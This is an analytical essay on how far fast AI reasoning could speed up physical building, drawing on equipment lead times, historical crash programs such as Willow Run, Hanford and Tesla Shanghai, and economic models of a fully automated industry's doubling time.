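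Fast thinking should help most with steps that are slow because of present technique, since finding a better method is an intellectual problem. But a new method has to be tested, and the test can take longer than the time the method saves. A cement that hardens in a day is of little use for a bridge until engineers know whether it cracks after five winters, though a builder who needs a shed to last three years can skip that test.

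### Queues for scarce equipment in 2026

Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between power plants, the grid and big users, show that a delivery time can include a long queue as well as the time needed to make the product. According to *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times*, by the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie, the average wait rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024. Making a transformer presumably didn't become much slower in three years, so most of the extra 70 weeks was probably spent waiting for a factory slot or materials. The original 50 weeks may also have included some queueing.

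Waits for grid equipment have stayed long. In the second quarter of 2025, Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* put the average wait at 128 weeks for power transformers and 143 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. Switchgear, the equipment that disconnects circuits, took 44 weeks. By May 2026, analysts at the accounting firm PwC were citing waits of up to four years for the largest transformers (pv magazine, 2026).

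Gas turbines are scarcer still. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), an executive at the manufacturer Mitsubishi Power said lead times had risen from two years just after the pandemic to five years or more, and that his firm was signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034. In June 2026, according to S&P Global, the competing manufacturer Siemens Energy was full until its 2028 financial year, and its slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling up quickly. Manufacturers benefit when buyers feel rushed, but their order books support the claim that waits are long.

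The length of such a queue is roughly the backlog divided by yearly output. In October 2026 the American manufacturer GE Vernova (2026) reported 122 gigawatts of gas turbine orders and reservations. The company planned to reach a rate of 20 gigawatts a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026), and at that rate the backlog would take about six years to clear. It also plans to produce 24 gigawatts in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If output rises steadily between those dates, the company will clear the backlog in 2031. Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026) reported in July that the company was taking reservations for 2031, which fits this estimate.

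Other equipment from the same company arrives much sooner. In November 2026 GE Vernova sold three wind turbines to a German utility, with delivery to begin in August 2027 and the wind farm to start running that December. Each turbine is small, at 5.5 megawatts, and produces no power when there is no wind. A project that could accept those limits would wait nine months for generating equipment instead of five years. Some of the benefit of fast thinking would probably come from many substitutions like this.

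Projects can also be held up waiting for memory chips, which AI computers need in large numbers. In April 2026 the head of Samsung's memory business warned of "significant shortages" through at least 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK hynix warn AI-driven memory shortages could last until 2027* (2026), and customers were reserving supplies years ahead.

A buyer can get a turbine sooner by paying more, by buying someone else's place in the queue, or by having a government order the factory to serve them first, but because production is limited, other buyers then wait longer. Long lead times are therefore a poor guide to how soon a rich or well-connected buyer could get a single turbine. They matter far more for a buyer who wants a hundred gigawatts, which would take GE Vernova five years to produce at its 2026 rate even if it supplied no one else.

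To shorten the queue for everybody, manufacturers have to produce more turbines. GE Vernova had installed about 325 new machines in its turbine factories by mid-2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine, and expected to have about 400 by the end of the year. Much of the growth to 30 gigawatts should fit inside its existing buildings, but the plan raises output by only half in about four years. The expansion is slow partly because manufacturers are cautious after having too many turbine factories for much of the previous decade. A planner who was certain of future demand, or didn't care about profit, could order more machines sooner. However, the Mitsubishi executive told S&P Global that the bottleneck was the capacity of the whole supply chain, so the turbine makers' suppliers would have to expand too.

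### Decisions, permits and rework

Some of the wait for transformers may come from buyers' own purchasing practices. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* quotes a broker, Patrick Tarver, who says there is no shortage. He says he can deliver a standard substation transformer within 12 to 14 months of the customer approving the drawings, and that utilities miss out because their approved-vendor lists keep unfamiliar suppliers from reaching anyone who could approve a purchase. He earns his living from such sales, and his estimate excludes the time before the drawings are approved. Power Magazine also notes that utilities have legitimate reasons for some of their rules, such as testing and cybersecurity. But if he is even partly right, some buyers are waiting two years or more for transformers they could get in a little over a year.

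Connecting a power plant to the American grid involves even more paperwork. The developer applies, the grid operator studies how the plant would affect the network, and then the two sign a contract. In 2025 the median time from application to contract was well over three years, and the median time from application to the start of operation was more than five, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures reported by the American Public Power Association. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) found that the median wait for plants that started operating in the first half of 2026 was 4.8 years, down from 5.5 before.

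Much of this effort goes into plants that nobody will build. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75 percent. Faster analysis should help, and the American Public Power Association notes that many grid operators are already adopting AI software for their studies. But software can't make a landowner sign a lease, and a plant may have to wait for new power lines even after its contract is signed. A builder in a hurry could avoid the grid by generating power on site, but if it chose gas, it would have to wait for turbines.

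Decisions and permits are the delays that could in principle shrink most, because no physical process requires them to take years. But they take as long as the slowest person or office that must consent. Though a government can suspend its own rules overnight, a firm with fast AI advisers must still wait for approval unless it breaks the rules.

Thought can more directly reduce rework, which means doing a job again because somebody got it wrong. Better drawings and closer checking prevent some mistakes, and careful planning can stop a client from changing its mind halfway through. In the DuPont test, design changes and a decision to take back work from subcontractors altered about 40 percent of the project's plan. Kelley and Walker's team produced a new schedule with only a tenth of the original effort. Fast planners could do this every hour, but they couldn't recover what had been spent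 on walls already built in the wrong place.

### How much of a construction schedule is work?

*How Big Things Get Done* (Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, 2023) reports that only 8.5 percent of the more than 16,000 large projects in Flyvbjerg's data met both their budget and their schedule. This is weak evidence about the minimum time a project physically needs, because it compares results with what the projects' promoters promised. A project can finish late because the work went badly or because the promised schedule was unrealistic.

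In a time-on-tools study, an observer walks around a building site at random moments and records what each worker is doing. Such studies commonly find that workers spend less than half of their paid hours on the building work itself. They spend the rest waiting for materials or instructions, fetching things, walking about and taking breaks. Some of this time is necessary, since workers have to move materials to where they are needed.

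Paid hours are also a small part of the week. DuPont authorized only a 40-hour week for its test plant, so work was under way for less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours. If workers used their tools for 40 percent of that time, tools were in use for under 10 percent of the week. Kelley and Walker's crash durations assumed bigger crews but the same 40-hour week, so even their fastest schedule was far from a physical limit. The plant could not necessarily have been built ten times faster, because concrete was already hardening overnight and delivery times didn't depend on the site's working hours. But for steps that depend mainly on labor, ordinary practice is much slower than what is physically possible.

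Better planning alone closed a good part of the gap in one case that DuPont did carry out. The company regularly had to shut down production units at its Louisville works for maintenance, and the lost output was expensive. Switching to the critical path method cut the average shutdown from 125 hours to 93, mainly through better analysis, and Kelley and Walker expected that speeding up the critical jobs would bring it to 78. The two had invented the method and were promoting it, and this was only one plant. The result is still striking, because the staff already had every reason to hurry and the computer used was far weaker than a modern phone.

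Louisville is also a favorable case, because nobody was waiting years for a transformer. In the small factory, equipment takes up more than half of the 26 months. Suppose the supplier's 14 months consist of 8 in the queue, 5 for manufacturing and 1 for shipping. Suppose also that concrete hardening takes 1 of the 3 months for foundations. Instant design cuts the total to 20 months. If the firm then pays to move to the front of the queue, the equipment arrives after 6 months. The 7 months of site work then determine when installation can start, and the total falls to 13 months.

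Next, the firm has its builders and installers work in three shifts. If they are as productive at night as by day, which is optimistic, the site work takes 3 months and installation takes 1. Delivery is then critical again, and the factory opens after 10 months, including 5 for making the equipment and 3 for commissioning. If suitable equipment already existed and took a month to ship, the factory would open after 7 months.

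## How fast have factories and industries been built in a hurry?

A few real projects have gone nearly as fast as the hypothetical seven-month factory in that calculation. Here are four, with what their builders had at the start or soon after.

| Project | Work began | First output | Full output | What the builders already had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow Run bomber plant | April 1941 | May 1942 | Spring 1944 | A bomber that another firm had designed |
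| Hanford B Reactor | Between June and October 1943 | September 1944 | February 1945 | A small test reactor, running from November 1943 |
| Tesla Shanghai | January 2019 | October 2019 | Around the end of 2021 | A car already in production in California |
| xAI's Colossus data center | May 2024 | September 2024 | February 2025 | An empty factory building and a supplier of finished chips |

"First output" here means a bomber that flew, a reactor that sustained a chain reaction, a batch of trial cars, or a computer ready for use. In every case except Hanford, going from first output to full output took longer than reaching first output.

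### Bombers and cargo ships

In December 1940 the American government asked Ford to build B-24 bombers, which the aircraft maker Consolidated had designed. Ford built a new plant for them at Willow Run, Michigan. Construction began on April 18, 1941, according to Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator Willow Run Assembly Plant*. That isn't an official source, but the date is consistent with *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame*, a history in the student newspaper The Washtenaw Voice, which reports that the first bomber left the line within 14 months of groundbreaking. That bomber flew on May 15, 1942, according to Business Insider.

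Ford had promised to build a bomber an hour, but took almost two more years to reach that rate. In April 1944, workers finished 453 aircraft in 468 working hours, according to The Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. The Army caused part of the delay. It released eight design changes before the end of 1941, and later changes sometimes stopped production altogether. There was also very little housing near the plant.

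A shortage of workers doesn't explain the whole delay. Employment peaked at about 42,500 in June 1943, nine months before output did. By June 1944, when the plant was still producing at close to its peak rate, it employed a third fewer people. Ford had moved some of the work to other manufacturers in the meantime, so higher productivity at the plant explains only part of the drop in employment.

American shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, a simple type of cargo ship, during the same war. The first took 150 days to launch, while its builders were also putting up the shipyard, according to *Liberty Ship SS Robert E. Peary built in 4 days*. Maritime Reporter (2014) says the average had dropped to 42 days by the middle of the war, and the French Ministry of Culture's *Liberty ship* gives an average of 70 days for the whole program.

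The record is far below any of these averages. Workers launched the *Robert E. Peary* 4 days and 15 hours after laying the keel, and delivered it three days later. Maritime Reporter calls this a publicity stunt. An average Liberty ship took 592,000 hours of labor, according to SS John W. Brown's *The Yards That Built Liberty Ships*. If the record ship needed as much, all between keel and launch, about 5,300 people would have had to be working on it at all times. Much of the work must have been done earlier and elsewhere, and *Liberty Ship Robert E Peary being launched* (Rickard, 2025) attributes much of the speed to large prefabricated parts.

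By 1943 the yards were finishing three Liberty ships a day. At 42 days per ship, that required about 126 ships under construction at once, compared with 450 at the original 150 days. The yards raised throughput by building many ships side by side, and faster builds meant they needed far fewer berths.

Building in a hurry also led to failures. The welded hulls of some Liberty ships cracked in cold water, and a few broke in two. Engineers worked out only afterwards how brittle the steel became at low temperatures.

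### Tesla Shanghai and Colossus

Tesla's Shanghai car factory is the standard modern example of fast construction. Tesla signed an agreement with the city in July 2018, got its land in October and broke ground on January 7, 2019 (Xinhua, *Tesla Breaks Ground on Gigafactory in Shanghai*, 2019). On October 24, the company reported that it was producing whole cars there on a trial basis (Ding, *Tesla's Shanghai Factory Edges Closer to Full Operation With Successful Pre-Production*, 2019).

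Published build times for the factory depend on where the count starts and ends. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of the research group Epoch AI count eight months from groundbreaking to trial cars. Tesla's announcement came nine and a half months after groundbreaking and 15 months after the agreement with the city. Preparatory work on the site had started in December 2018, according to The B1M's *Progress on Tesla's Shanghai "Gigafactory" Revealed*.

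Customers got their first cars on December 30, 2019. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory marks 3m vehicle production milestone* (2024) dates the millionth car to August 2022 and the two millionth to September 2023. The first million took 32 months and the second took 13. Tesla could also learn from its mistakes in California, where it struggled to mass-produce the same model for much of 2017 and 2018.

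Colossus is a data center in Memphis that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built to train its models. In *Our gigafactory of compute*, xAI says that others told it the job would take 24 months, but that it finished in 122 days and doubled the machine to 200,000 AI chips in another 92. The company's own timeline has 276 days between groundbreaking and full scale, which is still very fast but about two months longer than the 214 days in the advertised figures.

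xAI didn't have to put up the building. It took over a shuttered Electrolux factory, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Nor did it wait for the grid in the usual way. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* describes a power schedule that often ran ahead of the grid, and the company brought in gas turbines to generate its own electricity. The chips came from Nvidia, whose suppliers had spent months making them in plants that had taken years to build. The 122 days therefore measure how long it takes to fill an existing building with equipment that somebody else can deliver.

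xAI did something similar again, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Bisnow reports that its second Memphis site reached 200 megawatts in six months, while comparable projects by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15. If those figures compare like with like, ordinary data center schedules contain a lot of time that a determined builder can remove.

### Chip plants in Taiwan and Arizona

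Nobody has built an advanced chip plant at anything like that pace. In *No Permits, No Fabs*, VerWey (2021) looked at about 635 greenfield chip plants (new factories on empty sites) built worldwide between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production, not counting earlier time spent on permits. Because the sample includes ordinary projects as well as famous ones, it's a better guide to what a builder should expect than any list of the fastest projects.

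Japanese plants took 584 days on average, and plants in the Americas took 736. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwan's was 642. Chips became harder to make everywhere in those years, so physics is a poor explanation for the nine-month gap with Taiwan. VerWey blames American permitting for part of it. Lack of practice may matter too, because the United States started 55 such plants in the 1990s and only 22 in the 2010s.

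TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, broke ground on its Fab 18 in southern Taiwan on January 26, 2018, and planned to move in the machines about a year later (TSMC, 2018). In the second quarter of 2020, about 27 months after groundbreaking, the plant began volume production of the 5-nanometer chips it was designed to make (TSMC, *Letter to Shareholders*).

TSMC had started building its Arizona plant by June 2021 (South China Morning Post, *Taiwan chip maker TSMC has begun construction*), and the first machine went in on December 6, 2022 (Arizona Commerce Authority, *Governor Ducey, TSMC Mark Major Milestone*, 2022). *Advancing the Future of AI* (Keller, 2025) dates the start of high-volume production to the fourth quarter of 2024, at least 40 months after construction started. *Epilogue* (2026), a follow-up to a case study of the plant, dates it to early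 2025, about a year behind the original schedule. TSMC's annual report describes the same start as "earlier than scheduled", presumably because the company had already postponed the date.

The Arizona plant was smaller, with a planned output of 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year, compared with over a million a year for Fab 18's three phases. But TSMC already employed more than 10,000 people in Fab 18's science park in Taiwan, while for Arizona it had to send over a hundred newly hired American engineers to Taiwan for training (TSMC 2021).

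Officials in Arizona were more embarrassed by the comparison with Kumamoto, Japan. According to Bue (2026), in *Chips in the Desert*, TSMC completed a plant there in just two years, though the Arizona project was much larger and more complex. The two years cover only the time to the plant's opening. Construction began in April 2022 and volume production at the end of 2024, about 32 months later, which is still roughly eight months to a year faster than Arizona.

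Machinery is much of the reason these plants take so long to build. A large plant can hold 2,000 machines, each with an average of 50 connections for things such as power, gases and water, according to Semiconductor Digest. An industry speaker quoted in the same article said that one very large Taiwanese plant took about 20 months. That is still longer than Willow Run took to produce its first bomber or Hanford took to achieve its first chain reaction.

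### The Manhattan Project

The B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, was part of the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, but for most of the next four years the American effort consisted of committees and laboratory research. The Army took over in mid-1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge that September. On December 2, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction, and later that month President Roosevelt approved full-scale production plants. The first bomb exploded in a test on July 16, 1945, only 31 months after that approval.

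The B Reactor at Hanford took between 11 and 16 months to build, depending on the start date. Hanford Site's *B Reactor*, the official account, says work began in October 1943. The Columbian's *How a small reactor in Eastern WA became the world's first nuclear* has excavation starting on August 27 that year, and the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Hanford B Reactor* gives June 7. The sources probably count different amounts of site preparation. Operators loaded the fuel on September 13, 1944, and reached a chain reaction on September 26. More than 45,000 people worked at the whole Hanford site at its height, according to the National Park Service's *Hanford*.

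The builders saved time by starting before they fully understood how the reactor would behave. Most of the research behind the design was barely a year old, as ASCE notes, and the test reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, first ran in November 1943, after work at Hanford had begun. The B Reactor lost power and shut down within hours of starting up. Xenon-135, a product of fission, was absorbing the neutrons that sustained the reaction. The physicists had asked for 1,500 fuel channels, but DuPont, which built the reactor, had added 504 more as a safety margin. Fuel in the extra channels overcame the xenon, and the reactor reached full power in February 1945. Without that margin, DuPont might have had to rebuild the core.

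Plutonium was one way to a bomb. The other was uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nobody knew how to separate it on an industrial scale, so Groves ended up building three kinds of plant at Oak Ridge, partly as insurance against one of them failing:

| Plant | How it separated uranium-235 | Construction began | First output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12 | Magnets bent beams of charged uranium atoms, the lighter ones more sharply | February 1943 | Early 1944 |
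| K-25 | Uranium gas leaked through porous barriers, the lighter molecules slightly faster | 1943 | Early 1945 |
| S-50 | Lighter molecules drifted toward the hot side of thin, tall columns | July 1944 | Fall 1944 |

All three plants had problems. The first magnets at Y-12 short-circuited, and the project had to send them back to the manufacturer. Copper for their coils was scarce, so the Treasury lent more than 13,000 metric tons of silver to use instead. Builders were putting up K-25, one of the largest buildings in the world, before anyone had a barrier that worked well enough. Contractors copied a Navy pilot plant and started up the first part of S-50 in 69 days, but leaks kept the whole plant from running properly until the following spring.

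The plants had begun as alternatives, but Groves eventually ran them in sequence. S-50 raised the uranium-235 content to just under 0.9 percent, K-25 raised it to several percent and later to more than 20, and Y-12 brought it to over 80. By late July 1945 they had produced enough enriched uranium for one bomb.

Most of the money went into these plants. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history, *The New World* (1962), gives the spending to the end of 1945:

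| Where the money went | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium enrichment | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, weapon design | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Overhead and heavy water plants | 64 | 3% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for 84 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending, more than 20 times as much as Los Alamos. This comparison understates the thinking involved, since the plants also had to be designed. Spending is also a poor measure of time, because a cheap step can hold up an expensive one. But production did hold up the uranium bomb. Los Alamos had finished the design by February 1945 and then had to wait about five months for the uranium.

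The plutonium bomb is a more mixed case, because faster thinking could have sped up only some of the work. Los Alamos had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in the uranium bomb. In 1944, samples from the Oak Ridge test reactor showed that reactor-made plutonium gave off too many stray neutrons for this to work. Some physicists had suspected this, but they needed the samples to measure it. Los Alamos then reorganized around a much harder design, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium. Faster thinkers could have worked out that design sooner, and perhaps prepared it in advance. But they would still have had to wait for plutonium from Hanford, which sent its first shipment to Los Alamos early in 1945, according to the Department of Energy (2020).

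### How fast whole industries have grown

A single plant may be fast because everyone else gives way to it. When an entire industry expands, its factories compete for the same machines, materials and workers. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, compared how fast production grew before and after six sudden jumps in demand. A multiplier of 2.8 means that each year's output was 2.8 times that of the year before. The last two columns follow from their figures:

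| Case | Yearly multiplier before | After | After ÷ before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
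| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière, who were trying to forecast robot production, summarize the effect of a demand shock as an acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2 times. That range covers the cases they consider most comparable. Across the whole table, the ratio runs from about 1.2 to 4.7.

Synthetic rubber grew fastest, but it started from almost nothing, and growth on that scale is much easier from a tiny base. After Japan's conquests cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber, American output of synthetic rubber went from roughly 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. Drones grew slowest, at 1.32 times a year, which is surprisingly low. Denain and Rivière write that production of small attack drones went from artisan workshops to over 2 million a year, and that growth must have been far faster. The drone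 row probably covers a wider group of drones, most of which had little to do with the war.

The ratio is hard to apply to another industry. Artillery shells and American tanks both have a ratio of 1.7, but shell production went from flat to doubling every 16 months, while tank production went from doubling about every nine months to doubling every six months. The final doubling times are easier to interpret. Nothing in the table doubled faster than about every five months, even with government funding during a war.

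The fastest growth also did not last. American factories made about 19,000 military aircraft in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944. Output rose to two and a half times its 1941 level in 1942, then grew by 80 percent in 1943 and only 12 percent in 1944. Planes were getting bigger, so output by weight slowed less sharply, and by 1944 the government no longer needed as many planes as factories could make. Still, much of the early growth came from converting civilian industry to war production, which a country can do only once. The government stopped civilian car production in February 1942, which freed the industry's factories, machine tools and workers for the war.

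Converting an existing plant still saves time in America and Europe. Denain and Rivière estimate that fully converting an American car assembly plant takes 6 to 10 months, while a greenfield plant takes two years or more in most Western countries. In China, new factories usually take 10 to 12 months, and 6 to 9 at best, so conversion saves little time there. They treat these times as the delay between a surge in demand and a rise in output well above its existing trend. Drones are a partial exception because workshops can start making them without a purpose-built factory.

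The lower end of the Chinese range is optimistic if it rests mainly on Tesla, whose trial production is documented only after nine and a half months. The gap between China and the West is better established, and VerWey found a smaller gap for chip plants. Western builders could evidently save months before reaching physical limits.

### Why the famous cases are an uncertain guide

People remember fast projects because they were fast. The *Robert E. Peary* took about a fifteenth as long to launch as the average Liberty ship took to build, so anyone who predicted output from the record ship would have overestimated it about fifteenfold. But a single car factory built in nine months is enough to refute the claim that building one must take two years, even if most builders could not repeat it.

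The fastest times also leave out work done elsewhere. The record ship was assembled at its berth from large finished sections, and Colossus was built from ready-made chips and servers. As with gas turbines, this matters most for large orders. Four months might be realistic for one more data center, but suppliers would need new plants to equip a hundred at once.

The wartime figures depended on political power as well as engineering. Governments took over civilian factories, rationed materials and told firms what to make. A state that used AI to plan a buildup could do the same, but a private company would need a government's help or enough money to outbid everyone else. The gain from converting existing factories also ends once there are none left to convert.

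People planned all of these projects at human speed, so the times don show how quickly a fast thinker could have finished them. At Willow Run, engineers spent four months drawing up production plans, turning out five miles of blueprints a day, and then had to revise them whenever the Army changed the aircraft. A fast thinker could eliminate most of that time. It might also shorten the 22 months it took to get from the first bomber to a rate of one an hour, to the extent that people spent those months finding faults and working out better methods.

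The saving would be smaller at Hanford, where DuPont built the B Reactor while its design was still changing. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers throughout, so their figures have the same limitation as the older ones.

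## How fast could a fully automated industry grow?

The wartime buildups all relied on human workers, who take years to raise. If machines could do every job in the supply chain, including making more machines, then a set of mines, power plants, factories and robots could build a second set, and the two sets could build two more.

A self-replicating industry can copy itself as a whole even if no single robot in it can. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, describes an array of machines that make parts for one another and can replicate only as a group.

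### Why a fixed workforce keeps growth slow

If a workshop with ten machinists and ten lathes buys ten more, its output barely rises, because nobody is free to run them. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that whole economies face the same problem. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of what they reinvest only replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without more people to staff them.

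Adding capital alone can then raise output only up to a ceiling set by labor, as in the model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026). If people and machines start out contributing equally and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, adding machines can at most double output.

If factories can make the workers too, this ceiling disappears. Growth then depends on how long industry takes to produce a copy of itself.

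### Binder's estimate

Binder estimates that time from input-output tables, which record how much every industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity and ore go into aluminum and how much aluminum goes into aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and the latest detailed American tables cover 402 industries in 2017. Binder adds each industry's machines and buildings and how quickly they wear out. He replaces human workers with robots and data centers, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this maximum.

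A toy example shows why the growth rate has a maximum. Suppose that in a year one robot can either make two tons of steel or turn one ton of steel into another robot. If a third of the robots make steel and the rest build robots, all the steel gets used and the number of robots grows by two-thirds a year. If only a tenth make steel, there is only enough steel for the number to grow by a fifth. Von Neumann's growth rate is the rate under the best possible mix. In matrix terms, the rate comes from an eigenvalue and the mix is the corresponding eigenvector.

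Before the current interest in AI, Vienneau (2014) pointed out in *Even If Workers Could Live On Air* that if wages are zero, the same mathematics describes an economy in which robots produce robots, and that its growth rate is finite.

Binder published the calculations as a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, and no academic paper seems to stand behind them. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* uses 398 of the 402 industries and gives these growth rates, from which the doubling times follow (0.693 divided by the rate):

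| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor, plants keep their present hours | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Robots and computers at realistic cost, present hours | 0.56 | 15 months |
| The same, but plants run as in an emergency | 0.79 | 11 months |
| The same, plus costlier mining and construction lags | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, but plants never stop | 0.95 | 9 months |

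The construction lags average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Binder supports his building times partly with Tesla's Shanghai factory, which he says was built in 168 days. That figure can only cover the building, since Tesla reported trial production nine and a half months after groundbreaking. His result doesn't depend on the figure, because a six-month average lag corresponds to a building that takes a year. Builders use materials gradually, so the average beam or pipe waits only about half the construction time.

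Labor is cheap in this model. A $30,000 robot that works almost nonstop replaces about four people, and a $425,000 server, including its share of a data center, replaces more than a hundred. If robots cost ten times as much and the work took ten times as much computing, the economy would double in just over two years at present operating hours, instead of 15 months. Binder's article describes the effect of a tenfold cost increase as insignificant, which somewhat understates it, but two years is still far shorter than the few decades a doubling takes now.

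These figures describe an economy that produces machinery, metals, energy and factories, and very little else, so they are a better guide to material power than GDP forecasts. They also assume that the economy reinvests all its output. If it reinvested half, Binder expects it would double every 20 months.

Binder holds technology fixed at 2017 methods, which firms chose when workers were expensive. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* drops that restriction but still allows only methods that somebody has used. Robots don't need offices or payroll departments. An economy that doubles every year has little use for a machine that lasts 30 years, so it can build cheaper ones. It can also return to older methods that need less machinery. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers used less machinery per ton than a 2017 mill with five, and the maximum growth rate Binder calculates for the American economy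 has more than halved since 1947. With changes like these, he gets a doubling time of four to eight months.

He acknowledges that these adjustments are uncertain. He wrote the appendices with heavy AI assistance, calls them less polished than the main text, and revised his growth rates down moderately in May 2026 after recalibrating the cost of robots and computing. The estimate of about a year is better supported because it relies on factories that already exist, and other rich countries' tables give similar results. But he assumes full automation, and none of this is evidence that it will happen.

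### Getting there from today's economy

An economy settles into doubling every year once it has the right mix of industries. The American economy is far from that mix, with plenty of restaurants and housing but few machine tool makers. It resembles the toy example when only a tenth of the robots make steel.

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models the changeover. A planner decides every year which industries to expand, while each industry can produce only as much as its existing plant and supplies allow, and consumption may not fall below today's level. Binder uses electricity and other utilities as his measure of overall size, because everything needs energy and power plants take a lot of capital. These are his results with plants running around the clock:

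| Share of output reinvested, at most | Construction lag | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years later |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years later |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years later |
| 30% | None | 3.8 years | 2.8 years later |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 years later |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | More than 3.3 years later |

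His headline figures, four years for the first doubling of electricity and two for the next, are close to those in the second row. Machinery and metals double much sooner, within months, because the country starts with so little of them compared with what fast growth needs. For someone who wants weapons, that may matter more than total electricity. Tearing up existing buildings and machines for reuse hardly helps, since people are still using most of what exists and a factory can't use the rest. Even recovering everything, which is unrealistic, would save a few months at most.

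A simpler calculation in the same post shows that the size of the initial investment matters little. If investors put 13 percent of GDP each year into an automated sector that reinvests all its output, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 percent, it takes about twelve, so investing 130 times less delays the doubling by about seven years. A small group could in principle end up with a huge industry, but only if no larger group starts in the meantime.

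The model is weakest on individual products. Binder groups the economy into 71 broad sectors to keep the calculation manageable, so a shortage of one part may not show up in a sector's average. He also leaves order backlogs, such as the one for gas turbines, out of his later work on lags. That is reasonable for estimating the long-run growth rate, but builders would still face those backlogs in the first few years.

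A LessWrong commenter raised this problem for advanced chips, which he thought might hold up growth by the fourth doubling, if not the first. Binder replied that chip plants are a small part of total capital and that the economy could start building more of them early to make up for their long lead times. But he hadn't studied chips in detail, and he accepted that a larger sector could contain an unnoticed bottleneck.

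### How many robots by 2030?

Denain and Rivière examine the kind of detail that Binder's model averages away. They mostly set aside robots that build robots and ask how many humanoid robots ordinary human managers and workers could produce. Factories produced about 16,000 in 2025. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand practically unlimited, Denain and Rivière estimate that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require unusual luck.

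Building factories would take much of 2028, leaving about two years of actual growth. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly 110 million square feet of factory, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would need around 40,000 workers and running them another 40,000 to 120,000, which are small numbers for a large country.

The parts are harder to get. Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful, but a humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and each robot needs six, so current output is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if they get all of it. The supply of cycloidal reducers, another type, limits production to the same number. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as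 many reducers or more.

Still, a reducer is much easier to make than a chip, because its tolerances are in micrometers and it doesn't need a clean room. Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could raise output 10- to 30-fold under a demand shock, and the upper part of their range comes from that estimate.

Binder's model reaches about 20 million robots in total around its fourth year and hundreds of millions by its eighth. As a sanity check, he compares the early years with Epoch's forecast, and the two are roughly compatible. The large gap appears later, once robots make up most of the workforce that builds robots, which is after Denain and Rivière's forecast ends.

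### Forethought's two methods

Forethought estimated the first doubling time of a self-replicating robot industry in two ways. One compares the value of a factory with the value of its annual output. If a billion-dollar factory makes a billion dollars' worth of new equipment each year, the stock of equipment can double in about a year.

For American manufacturing in 2022, Forethought gives $2.6 billion of output and $5.4 billion of physical capital. These must be trillions. An output of $2.6 billion would be about $8 per American, and Binder's figures put all private plant and equipment in the country at about $27 trillion. The slip doesn't affect the answer, since only the ratio matters, and 5.4 divided by 2.6 is about two years. (The note also prints the formula upside down, with output divided by capital.)

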